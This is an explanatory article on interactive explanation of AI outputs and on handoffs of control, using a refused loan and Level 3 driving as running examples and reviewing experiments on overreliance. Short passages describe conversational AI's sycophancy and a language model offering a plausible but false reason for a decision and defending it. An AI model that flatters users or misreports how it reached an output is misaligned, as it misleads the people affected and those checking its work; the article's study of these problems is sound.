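# Interactive explanation and the transfer of control when people and AI systems decide together

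## Joint decisions, explanations and handoffs defined

A joint decision is one whose outcome depends on both a person's judgement and an AI system's output or action. A radiologist makes one when reading a scan on which software has marked a suspect area. Another example is a car that steers itself along the motorway and returns control to the driver at roadworks. Such decisions raise the practical questions of what explanation the system should give the person and how control over the next step should pass between them. The literature on explanation comes mostly from computer science, where the field is called explainable AI. Much of the thinking about control began in aviation and has since extended to cars.

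Under this definition, if a bank's program refuses an application and no employee looks at it, the bank has automated the decision. It becomes a joint decision only if the applicant appeals and an officer reopens the file. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal without reading it is a harder case. The procedure includes a person, but the outcome would be the same without her, so the decision is still automated.

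### A refused loan and a car that returns control

Suppose a lender's model scores applications and recommends which to refuse, and a loan officer makes the final choice. A refused applicant has days to ask why, correct a wrong figure or appeal, and a day's delay does her little harm. In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) use a refused loan to show what they think most explanations of AI outputs lack. The applicant gets a list of weighted factors, but she also needs to ask "what if" questions, compare her case with others and learn how to appeal.

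Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away under set conditions but must resume driving when the car signals. Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz* (2026) explains that the driver may read but not sleep, because the car can require a takeover within a few seconds. The signal is called a takeover request, or a transition demand in UN vehicle rules. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for those rules, requires the car to suspend any built-in screen the driver is using for other activities as soon as it issues this request.

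Level 3 cars are rare and getting rarer. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), UN rules now permit the system at up to 130 km/h, but only a few countries, among them Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have adopted the change into national law. BMW is dropping its version from this year's 7 Series. Mercedes-Benz, which in December 2021 became the first carmaker to meet the international Level 3 requirements, has left the feature out of its updated S-Class and EQS. It is working on a successor but has given no date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Cost and weak demand explain most of the retreat. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* also cites the "handover problem", in which the car has to detect a hazard, alert the driver and keep driving safely until the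 driver responds. Level 3 is still a good test case for handoffs because it lets drivers stop paying attention and then requires them to take back control.

The loan and the car differ in how much time a person has to decide. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure of this from power grid control rooms. The "last time to decide" is the deadline for an action's effect minus the time the action needs. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in twenty minutes and relieving it takes eight, the operator has twelve minutes to think, ask or argue. The loan applicant has days, while the driver has only a few seconds, including the time it takes to look up.

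### Static and interactive explanation

A static explanation is an account of an AI output that the system produces once and the recipient cannot question, such as a fixed list of the most influential factors. An interactive explanation is one the recipient can question, test and challenge over several turns.

Suppose the refused applicant receives a list of three factors: high debt relative to income, a short time in her current job, and a missed payment last spring. She cannot tell from the list whether a smaller loan would have been approved, or whether the missed payment, which she disputes, made the difference. With an interactive explanation, she could ask the system both questions, get answers computed from the model that scored her, and then challenge the payment record.

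The answers she wants are counterfactuals, statements of what would have had to be different for the system to give another result. An explanation is interactive if the recipient's question can change what she learns about the decision, and a counterfactual alone does not make it so. A refusal letter might state that another €300 of monthly income would have changed the result, but the letter would still be static, since the applicant did not choose which change to test and cannot try a different one. Herrera and colleagues list counterfactual examples among the forms that a system's opening explanation can take, before anyone has asked anything. A chat window that only rewords the same three factors is not interactive either.

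A driver who has four seconds to take control cannot hold a conversation with the system. Any explanation that helps at that moment has to be short and prepared in advance, and the driver has to ask questions before or after the journey.

### Appropriate reliance and overreliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, though people also make the opposite mistake of overruling it when it is right. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general, called overreliance "misuse" and warned that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

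Disagreeing with the system more often does not by itself improve decisions. Suppose a model's recommendation to grant or refuse a loan is right in 90 files out of 100. An officer who always follows it decides 90 files correctly and overrelies in the other ten. A colleague who has been told to show more independence overrules the model in ten files picked at random. On average, nine of those ten recommendations were right, so he corrects one error, introduces nine, and ends with 82 correct files. To improve on the model, he needs some sign of which recommendations are wrong, and explanations are supposed to provide it. Lending is harder still because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so nobody can directly check whether a refusal was right.

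Overreliance in this sense does not imply fault. If a Level 3 car fails to detect a barrier and gives no signal while the driver is reading, the driver is following a system that is wrong, even though the rules allow the driver to read. At Level 2, reading would also break the rules.

### Control and the ways of dividing it

Control is the power to determine the next action, together with the practical ability to use it. A person can have the power without the ability. A driver absorbed in a newspaper, for example, still has the power to steer but momentarily lacks the ability, and a loan officer whose employer allows one minute per file is only slightly more able to overrule a decision.

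When a system gives advice, control stays with the person, whereas a system that has been delegated an action carries it out itself. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, class warnings and decision support as advice because the human still has to decide and act. Automatic emergency braking belongs with delegated action because it acts itself and can override the driver. Time pressure makes the distinction less clear. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which instructs pilots to climb. Pilots are expected to begin within five seconds. They may disregard the instruction if they are certain that it is wrong, so it is formally advice, but they have little time to become certain.

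In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing and trading control. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times. A lane-keeping system shares control with the driver when it nudges the steering wheel as the driver steers. A Level 3 car trades control with the driver, because only one of them drives at a time.

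The border between sharing and trading control depends on what counts as a task. Inagaki recognises three kinds of sharing. In extension, one party adds to the other's capability, as power steering does. In relief, the computer lightens the driver's burden, as lane-keeping does. In partitioning, each takes a separate part of the work, for instance when the driver steers and the computer holds the speed. De Winter and colleagues would not call this last arrangement sharing, because they treat speed as a separate task that the driver has traded to the cruise control. Both descriptions fit, but treating steering and speed as separate tasks is more useful for studying how control passes. A driver can take back the steering and leave the speed with the machine, and must then know which of the two he controls.

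A handoff is the transfer of control over a task or case between a person and a machine, in either direction. Trading control consists of handoffs, but control can be shared without them. In the car, the takeover request begins a handoff to the driver. In lending, a handoff happens when the system passes a doubtful application to an officer who then decides it. Herrera and colleagues extend the term to audit triggers and reports to a regulator, which transfer information and duties but not necessarily control over the case.

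Another recent use of the word comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The report capitalises "Handoff" to mean AI companies' ongoing delegation of all their research and development functions, including high-level decisions, to AI agents working inside the company. It counts Handoff as complete once no human remains in the loop. This is a lasting transfer of whole functions, while the handoff of a driving task or a loan file concerns one stretch of road or one applicant and can pass control from person to AI or from AI to person.

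### Approving, supervising and the levels of automation

Mussi and colleagues describe two very different ways railway controllers may work with an AI system to reschedule delayed trains. In one, the system detects a problem, selects a timetable change and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the delay thresholds. In the other, controllers and an AI assistant explore solutions together, and each can check the other's proposals. A careful loan officer might work with a scoring model in a similar way.

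A simpler arrangement requires a person to approve each action. If the person does nothing, the action waits, whereas under supervision it goes ahead. A manager may therefore notice when an approver stops paying attention, because actions queue up or the approver starts approving everything, but a supervisor's inattention may leave no trace until the system makes a mistake.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, also from 1978, orders these arrangements. Inagaki reproduces a simplified version, summarized below.

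| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or at its own discretion | The action goes ahead |
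| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

The important step for a joint decision is from level 5, where the person's silence counts as refusal, to level 6, where it counts as consent.

A single number for a whole system hides the fact that its functions can be automated to different degrees. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers need an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Their model gives a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The lender's system might gather credit records and compute a score with no human help. For the decision it might stop at level 4, where it recommends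 and the officer chooses. The action might be left entirely to the officer, who sends the letter.

The early functions affect the later ones. In Inagaki's example, an airliner's warning system detects an engine fire during take-off but holds back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to perhaps 400 feet. The delay makes sense because an alarm at the wrong moment can itself be dangerous. The pilots still make every decision, but they rely on information that the system has already filtered. A loan officer is in the same position if her screen shows the score but leaves out the applicant's dispute over the missed payment.

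The scale also does not account for time or knowledge. Level 6 includes a two-second veto, a two-day veto, and a veto held by someone who has never seen the system fail. The levels record who may act, but not whether that person has control in the full sense of having both power and ability.

### One proposal for explanation and control together

Herrera and colleagues argue that many documented harms from AI come not only from errors in the model but also from breakdowns in the joint work, where people trust an output too much or too little, cannot contest it, or cannot find out how the institution reached its decision. They propose making explanation a continuing exchange that supports sensemaking, safe handoffs of control, the differing roles of the people involved, and accountability. Sensemaking is the process by which people build and revise an account of what is going on so that they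 can act. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

This position paper proposes a conceptual framework and, by its own account, tests nothing. The framework suits the refused loan well, because the applicant has time for several rounds of questions and a reason to ask them. It suits the car much less, since a framework built around dialogue may not have much to offer a person who must act before the first answer could arrive. The proposal raises the questions of whether people should be able to question an explanation as they work, and whether doing so helps them to keep control, give it up and take it back at the right moments.

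## The argument for explanation as a continuing exchange

The argument for letting people question an explanation has four premises:

1. People ask different questions about the same output, and their questions change as they work.
2. A fixed account answers only some of those questions.
3. An exchange can answer the rest.
4. Better answers lead to better decisions, or to fairer challenges.

If all four premises are true, people who have the time should get an explanation they can question. The first concerns how people explain things to each other, which philosophers and psychologists have studied at length. The second and third depend mostly on what software can work out about a model. The fourth is a prediction about behaviour, and it is the least secure, because a person can get a good answer and still decide badly.

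### A loan score and the questions it raises

A very simple scoring rule makes the premises easier to test. Suppose the lender calculates

score = 2 × income (in €10,000s) − 3 × missed payments + years employed

and approves anyone who reaches 6. An applicant earns €30,000, has one missed payment on file and has been in her job for two years. She scores 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, and the lender refuses her.

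A static explanation would give her the breakdown: +6 for income, −3 for the missed payment, and +2 for years employed. The figures are accurate and add up to her score, but she may well have more questions.

She might ask why the lender refused her and approved a colleague. He earns €25,000, has never missed a payment and has been in his job for a year, which gives him a score of 5 + 1 = 6. She earns more and has been employed longer, so her missed payment put her behind. She might then ask about a neighbour who earns €40,000, matches her on everything else and scored 7, where the entire difference is due to income. Both answers are correct, although they give different reasons for the same refusal.

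Next she asks some what-if questions. An income of €35,000 would have given her 7 − 3 + 2 = 6, which is enough. Asking for a smaller loan would have made no difference, because the formula doesn't include the size of the loan.

When she asks what she can change, the system can calculate that earning another €5,000 a year or staying another year in the job would close the gap, but not which of these is realistic for her. Somebody has to tell it which inputs a person can change, and that getting a pay rise may be harder than staying in the same job for another year.

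Finally she replies that the missed payment is an error. The system can calculate that with a clean record she would score 8 and the lender would approve her, but it cannot determine whether she paid. The formula takes the 1 as given, so no explanation of the score can settle the dispute, however long the conversation. Settling it requires a bank statement and someone with the authority to correct the file.

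### Why people's questions differ

The applicant's first two questions take a typical form, according to Miller's (2017) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people seeking an explanation nearly always ask why something happened instead of something else. He calls this alternative the foil. The colleague and the neighbour supply two different foils. Miller also describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide and judged what had caused the result. The participants' gaze followed the path one ball would have taken without the collision.

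Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, a point *Explainable AI* (2017) takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, and can give a complete answer without knowing every cause of either. This matters for models with millions of internal values, where a full causal account may be impossible for anyone to give.

Miller's survey adds that explanations are selective. People expect one or two causes of many, and which ones are useful depends on what the listener already knows. A loan officer who has just read about the missed payment learns little from a list of causes that puts it first. Explanations are also social because the explainer fits them to what she thinks the other person believes, though Miller does not mean that they have to be in words. Miller also warns against relying on statistics, since people find a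 generalisation such as "applicants like you often default" unsatisfying unless a cause comes with it.

Miller illustrates the claim that questions change along the way with an invented dialogue between a user and a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. The user asks why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how it determined the number of legs, and it highlights the ones it counted. Asked what the rule that spiders have eight legs is based on, it points to its training data. Finally, the user asks why it did not choose an octopus, and it answers that it classifies only arthropods. Each follow-up question grows out of the previous answer, and a designer would have no reason to put the point about octopuses in the opening explanation. Because the dialogue is invented, it is not evidence of how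 often questions develop this way.

Some philosophers dispute parts of this. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks that older theories can account for it even if it is. The first premise can still hold if some causal explanation is not contrastive, because it requires only that people want to know different things.

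Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection. As Herrera and colleagues summarise it, an explanation has value only relative to some purpose, which the system's builders should state openly. Talk of "user needs" can hide that designers or institutions, not the people affected, decided what those needs were. A lender could build a tool that responds well to questions about income and employment but offers no way to ask how often the lender's payment records are wrong. The premise is still true, but it doesn't settle whose questions a designer should answer. An officer deciding whether to trust a score and an applicant deciding whether to appeal will often want to know different things.

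### What a fixed account leaves out

The breakdown of +6, −3 and +2 answers one particular contrastive question, even though it looks like a neutral description of the score. It compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no missed payments and no time in the job. Mittelstadt and colleagues make this point about methods that measure an input's importance by switching it off. The software can't switch off a salary, so it has to compare the applicant's salary with another one, and it is unclear which to choose.

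Suppose the typical applicant earns €40,000, has never missed a payment and has been in the same job for four years, which gives a score of 12. The table shows the same refusal measured from both starting points.

| Input | Applicant's figure | Points compared with zero | Points compared with the typical applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | +6 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −3 | −3 |
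| Years employed | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Total | | 5 | 7 below the typical 12, so 5 |

Income is the applicant's greatest strength in one column and a weakness in the other, so a lender who prints only one column decides for her which question the explanation answers.

With more complicated models, a list of weights can also be wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt Miller's insect example to show this. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will still think so on learning that it has only three wings, since the bee probably lost one. If it has two wings, they may decide it is a fly. They will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can describe this, because the effect depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs.

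Most explanation software nonetheless produces simplified models of this kind. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer knows roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but a refused applicant given a list of weights does not know how far she can trust it, and may use it to predict the effect of a change well outside the range where it holds.

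A lender could include more answers in the letter, but if a model has 20 inputs and each could take four other values, there are 80 single changes to report and 3,040 ways of changing two inputs at once. Any letter short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of them.

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper suggests a different remedy. It urges developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. The loan score strongly supports this position, because anyone who has the formula can work out the exact answer to any what-if question by hand. The formula is a fixed account, but it contains the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The second premise is therefore false for models this simple, provided that the lender publishes the formula and the applicant can use it.

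Neither condition is guaranteed. Lenders may keep a formula secret to stop people gaming it, and some applicants will want help with the arithmetic. Few models have only three inputs. Even in the ideal case, publishing the formula doesn't resolve the disputed payment. So Rudin's remedy removes much of the need for a conversation about how the model works, but applicants still need a way to challenge its inputs.

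The loan score also counts against a more ambitious theory of explanation. In *Clarity in Complexity*, Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe (2025) reviewed 114 papers and concluded that explainability is not a property of a model but emerges through repeated exchanges in which the user and the system build up meaning together. This reasonably describes how someone comes to understand a complicated system, but it fits the loan score badly. The formula was easy to explain before anybody asked about it, and a more complicated one would have been harder to explain to the same person.

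### From question menus to conversation

The simplest interactive designs let people pick a question or change an input. Liao and colleagues interviewed designers of AI products and compiled a bank of 31 typical questions, such as how accurate the predictions are, why a case received its prediction and what the system would predict if the case were different. A menu can list such questions. Herrera and colleagues suggest going further, with a step-by-step guide that leads people to a suitable question when they do not know how to phrase their concern.

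What-if tools allow the user to alter a case and see the new result. Some software also searches for a change that would produce the result the user wants. Mittelstadt and colleagues set out one method, which looks for an altered case *c* that minimises

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where *x* is the real case, *f* is the model and *T* is the desired score. The first term penalises altered cases that miss the target, and raising λ makes that penalty harsher until the search finds a case that meets it. The second term, *d*, measures the distance from the real case, so that the applicant does not hear that she should have been a millionaire.

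The advice depends on how the program measures distance. Without changing her payment record, the applicant could reach exactly 6 by earning an extra €5,000 or by spending another year in her job. If the program counts income in tens of thousands of euros, the pay rise is a change of 0.5 and the extra year is a change of 1, so it recommends the pay rise. If it counts income in thousands, the pay rise is a change of 5, so it recommends waiting a year, even though the applicant and the lender's formula are the same. She can get round this problem if she can ask for other options.

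Users of dashboards that offer these functions still need to know which analysis to run. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that burden by letting people type their questions. Their system, TalkToModel, works with models that classify rows of data, such as loan applications or patient records.

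If the applicant typed "What if I earned €35,000?", a language model in TalkToModel would first translate her question into a small programming language, whose commands include selecting records, changing a value, making a prediction and searching for counterfactuals. Her question would become commands to select her record, set income to 3.5 and make a prediction. A separate program would run these commands on the lender's model, and the system would put the result into a prewritten sentence. TalkToModel also keeps track of the conversation, so if she followed up with "and if I'd also been there a year longer?", it could reuse the earlier commands.

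The language model therefore interprets the question but does not write the answer. Slack and colleagues chose prewritten sentences because a model that composes its own replies may invent information, which they considered unacceptable in high-stakes work.

The translation step can still go wrong. When the researchers checked the system's translations on three sets of questions, their best language model produced exactly the right commands for 63.5% of questions about German credit data, and for 44.6% of those that combined commands in ways not covered in training. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a new version could do, but the type of error still matters. Slack and colleagues force the language model to produce only valid commands, so when it misreads a question, the command will usually still run and return an accurate answer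 to something the user did not ask. TalkToModel reduces this danger by restating the question in its reply, for example by specifying that a figure applies to patients over 30.

Slack and colleagues checked their command language against Liao's question bank and found that it could express 30 of the 31 questions. This supports the third premise well for questions about the model. But the bank came from interviews with product designers, and it left out social questions that were beyond the system's scope, such as what results other people have had with it. The applicant's complaint about her payment record is also not about the model. TalkToModel could show her that the missed payment lost her three points, but it has no command for finding out whether she missed it.

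### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs start from an output the system has already produced. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks this is the wrong place to start when a person has to make the decision. He asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise, and never tells you what to choose. Miller argues that most decision support resembles Bluster.

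His alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. A loan officer would read the file and form a first view, perhaps that the bank should approve the loan. The system would then set out what supports approval, such as a steady income, and what counts against it, such as the missed payment. The officer could request the same for refusal, or for approval with a guarantor, and go back and forth before deciding. The system may shorten a long list of options, but it does not have to pick the best one.

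This differs from a contrastive explanation. If the system recommends refusal and the officer asks why not approval, a contrastive explanation gives her the reasons approval is worse, but not the best case for approval, which she needs if the recommendation is wrong. Miller believes that recommendations make people fixate on one answer, and that weighing evidence on both sides is closer to how experts already reason.

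Researchers have since built working versions. The tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) lets a user choose a possible diagnosis for a picture of a skin lesion and see which visual features count for and against it. The tool uses a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. This is usually calculated by dividing the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, then taking the logarithm. If 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions have an irregular border, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so an irregular border counts in favour of melanoma. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero.

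When the system withholds its recommendation, an officer who is less accurate than the model may avoid its mistakes but also lose some of its accuracy. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that the evidence-based approach improved accuracy overall, though people under-relied on the system slightly more than when it gave recommendations. The evidence may also imply a recommendation. An officer who sees five strong points for refusal and one weak point for approval knows what the model would recommend.

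Miller's informal support for the idea is thin. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the character he called Bluster to the other character, but the unflattering name may have swayed them. He also cites experiments in which the designs that made people think hardest reduced overreliance but were the least liked. Miller limits his proposal to decisions with medium or high stakes that come up rarely enough for people to explore the options. That would cover a difficult mortgage or an uncertain diagnosis, but not a driver with four seconds to take the wheel or an officer with a minute per file.

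### A loop that includes the institution

Herrera and colleagues want the exchange to continue beyond the screen. Their loop has four steps, which they call explain, feedback, update and govern. With the refused loan, the system would first give an explanation, such as the breakdown. The applicant would then ask a question or make a formal objection, such as "this payment record is wrong". In the third step, the system would present further evidence, state how uncertain it is, log the objection and decide whether a person needs to review the case. The last step adds institutional measures, including audits, records of the system's performance and justifications written for different readers.

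The "update" in this loop applies to the explanations and to the handling of disputed cases. Herrera and colleagues do not want the system to change its conclusions to please the user. They worry about sycophancy, the tendency of conversational AI to agree with people even when they are mistaken, and cite analyses of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations that found a marked tendency to open with "yes" or "correct" and match the user's point of view. The applicant's score should stay at 5 even if she insists ten times that she deserves the loan, but it should rise to 8 if the bank confirms that she made the payment, because an input has changed. The loop also keeps the original result on record so that an auditor can see what changed and why.

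Some objections concern values. An applicant might accept all the figures but argue that counting years in the same job is unfair to people who took time off to care for a child. This is a question of lending policy, which neither the applicant's persistence nor the system's fluency should settle. Herrera and colleagues would have the system state the assumption behind the rule, set out reasoned alternatives and pass the matter to someone with authority to decide it.

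The boundary is less clear over the long run, because Herrera and colleagues elsewhere allow feedback to retrain the model, which would eventually change its conclusions. Feedback might do this when it reveals a structural bias, for example, as long as safety policies constrain the learning. Retraining is compatible with the rule against pleasing users only if the institution first checks the evidence behind the feedback, and the paper leaves the details of that check open.

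A still more ambitious hope is that people and AI systems could share an understanding of a task and of each other's limits. Punzi, Setzu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, describe this as the ideal form of collaboration, but add that nobody has shown it to be achievable with current or foreseeable technology. The case for interactive explanation doesn't depend on this shared understanding, because the applicant can benefit from a correct answer about her score even if the system doesn't understand her.

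### Why better answers may not be enough

The fourth premise looks strongest when someone wants to challenge a decision. The applicant asks what would happen without the missed payment and learns that a correction would raise her score from 5 to 8, so the dispute is worth pursuing. Another applicant with an income of €10,000 and otherwise the same record would score 1, and removing the missed payment would raise her score only to 4. She may still want the record corrected, but she would know from asking the same question that this will not get her the loan.

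The link is weaker for the officer making the decision. Miller's 2023 paper reviews studies in which explanations did little to improve decisions because people paid them little attention. Those who did pay attention often became overconfident, in one case even when the explanations contained no useful information. Only experiments can show whether a chance to ask questions would solve this, or whether the people who ignored the list would ignore that chance as well.

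Explanations can also do harm. Herrera and colleagues cite Nannini and colleagues (2025), who warn of risks including new technical vulnerabilities, circular reasoning, failures of accountability and "fairwashing", in which an organisation uses explanations to make an unfair system look fair. Nannini and colleagues conclude that organisations should monitor and document explanations as they would any other source of risk, and should not assume that explaining a system makes it trustworthy.

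In the loan example, this can easily happen without a single false statement. When the applicant asks what she can change, the lender's system could truthfully reply that earning another €5,000 a year would be enough. That could send her looking for a better-paid job when her best option may be to contest the missed payment. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that the giver and receiver of an explanation may have different motives, and that the choice of explanation can steer someone away from contesting a decision. A lender might also attribute a refusal to an innocent-looking factor, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected characteristic.

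Mittelstadt and colleagues think more dialogue is part of the remedy, provided people can dispute whether a decision was justified as well as ask for information. An applicant who can ask further questions may discover the option the first answer left out. But she has to think of the question, and the lender still designs the system that answers it. A conversation also gives the lender more opportunities to persuade her. Herrera and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could let organisations show only favourable explanations, or shift responsibility onto users without giving them any real means of redress.

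### Whether the answer describes what the system did

All four premises assume that the answers are true. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. The breakdown of the loan score is faithful because it is the calculation itself. Explanations of a complicated model can be more or less faithful, and different methods can give conflicting lists of the factors that counted most.

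TalkToModel deals with such conflicts by testing the lists against the model. It takes the inputs that a list ranks highest, disturbs them slightly at random and records how much the prediction moves:

(1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here *x* is the case, *f* is the model, *εₙ* is the *n*th of *N* random disturbances, and *m* restricts the disturbance to the chosen inputs. Slack and colleagues use 10,000 disturbances, repeat the test for the top input, the top two and so on, and keep the list that changes the prediction most. If a list correctly identifies the important inputs, disturbing them should have a large effect.

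For the loan score, with disturbances of equal size, this test would favour a list that puts missed payments first, because their weight of 3 is larger than the 2 for income and the 1 for years employed. The breakdown puts income first, with +6. Both rankings are faithful to the formula, but the test measures how much a small change in each input moves the score, while the breakdown measures how many points each input contributed from a starting point of zero. A faithful answer can therefore mislead someone who takes it as the answer to a different question.

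The problem is more serious when a language model writes the explanation freely. If the applicant asks about the refusal, it might reply that she requested too much money for someone on her income. This is plausible but false, because the loan amount is not in the formula. The language model can produce such an answer from general knowledge of lending, without using the score. Follow-up questions do not reliably expose the mistake, since the same language model writes the next reply and can defend the first one just as fluently. If she suggests a reason herself, a sycophantic model may agree with her.

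Slack and colleagues propose a middle course for future systems, in which a language model would write the reply but have to base it on results calculated from the model being explained. An auditor could then check the reply against those results.

This comparison is not possible when the language model itself made the recommendation. Suppose a bank asks a model to read an applicant's whole file and recommend a decision, and the model recommends refusal "because of the missed payment". That explanation is also an output of the model, and may not describe how it reached the recommendation. The bank can test the explanation by deleting the missed payment from a copy of the file and running the model again several times, since its answers may vary. If the model still recommends refusal, the missed payment did not decide the matter on its own. If it switches to approval, the stated reason has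 some support, although the explanation may have left out other factors that mattered.

The bank can run this test, but the applicant can only if the bank gives her a tool that reruns the decision on altered data. For checking whether an explanation is true, a simple what-if tool connected to the system that made the decision is therefore more useful to her than a much more articulate assistant without that connection.

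## What experiments show about interactive explanation

The case for interactive explanation depends on the prediction that people who get better answers will make better decisions. To test it, researchers give people the same cases and the same AI advice, vary the explanation, and count how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. The results only partly support the prediction. People tend to like explanations they can explore, and they follow the advice more often when they have them, but much of that increase occurs when the advice is wrong.

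### Two measures of reliance

Suppose a loan officer records her own decision on a file before she sees the model's recommendation, and can then change her mind. When she and the model agree, her final decision reveals little about how much she relies on it, because she would probably have decided the same way alone. Disagreements reveal more, and since the only options are to approve or refuse, either her first decision or the model's recommendation must be right.

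Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which a person who was right resists wrong advice.

RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases where she was wrong at first and the model was right

RSR = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where she was right at first and the model was wrong

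An officer who always defers to the model scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and one who never defers scores 0 and 1. One who switches to the model's answer in a fixed share *p* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores *p* and 1 − *p*, which always add up to 1. A sum above 1 means that the officer can to some extent tell good advice from bad, which explanations are supposed to help with. An explanation that only makes the advice more convincing will raise RAIR and lower RSR.

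Neither measure covers cases in which the officer and the model make the same mistake. In those cases she follows bad advice without changing her decision, so the scores don't reflect the explanation's failure to alert her.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard, a script and a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the case of the refused loan (XAI is short for explainable AI). In it, 306 people each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and loan amount. After each judgment, they saw an AI prediction and could revise their answer. The AI was right in seven of the ten cases.

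One group saw only the prediction. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the factors that most influenced the prediction, the smallest change that would reverse it, and a what-if tool. A third group got the same five explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing questions from a menu. A fourth used the chatbot with a script that also steered them towards the three factors they had named as most important to their first decision, an idea borrowed from Miller's evaluative AI. The last group could type any question to an agent built on the language model GPT-4, which chose a suitable explanation method and generated its own wording for the result.

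The final column of the table applies each group's RAIR and RSR to 20 hypothetical disagreements between a person and the AI, with each of them right in ten.

| Help beyond the prediction | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Average time | Right in 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min | 9.2 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min | 7.9 |
| Scripted conversation | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min | 8.3 |
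| Scripted conversation with steering | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min | 7.8 |
| Language-model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min | 5.9 |

Every kind of explanation made people worse at holding on to a correct decision. All four drops in RSR were statistically significant, and the agent group scored significantly lower than the dashboard group. Only the scripted conversation raised RAIR significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% its members would have reached by always following the AI.

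In the imaginary disagreements, people without explanations correct 3.5 of their ten mistakes and resist 5.7 of the ten bad recommendations. With the agent, they correct 4.8 and resist 1.1. They therefore correct about one more mistake with the agent but accept between four and five more bad recommendations.

Accuracy in the experiment did not fall to match, because the two kinds of disagreement are not equally common when the AI is right 70% of the time. The agent would match the accuracy people reach with no explanation if the AI were right in about 3.5 disagreements for every one in which it was wrong (0.46 ÷ 0.13). For the scripted conversation, the ratio would have to be only about 1.4 (0.34 ÷ 0.25). The same change in people's behaviour would therefore look like a benefit if the model were very accurate and like a harm if it were poor. A lender that tracked only overall accuracy could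 miss this change completely.

The experiment has several limitations. The AI was wrong in only three cases, so each person's RSR is based on at most three decisions, and on fewer if they had got some of those cases wrong themselves. He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses (recorded them before collecting data) but added the agent group later as a follow-up, so the steepest drop in the table is an exploratory result that needs repeating. Participants with a chatbot had to view at least two explanations per case, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they are free to ignore the chatbot.

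A larger gap is that the experiment compared several interactive explanations with each other and with no explanation, but not with a fixed one. Even the dashboard let people choose what to look at and try out changes. The results give good reason to doubt that conversation prevents overreliance, but they cannot show that a fixed list of factors would have led to less of it.

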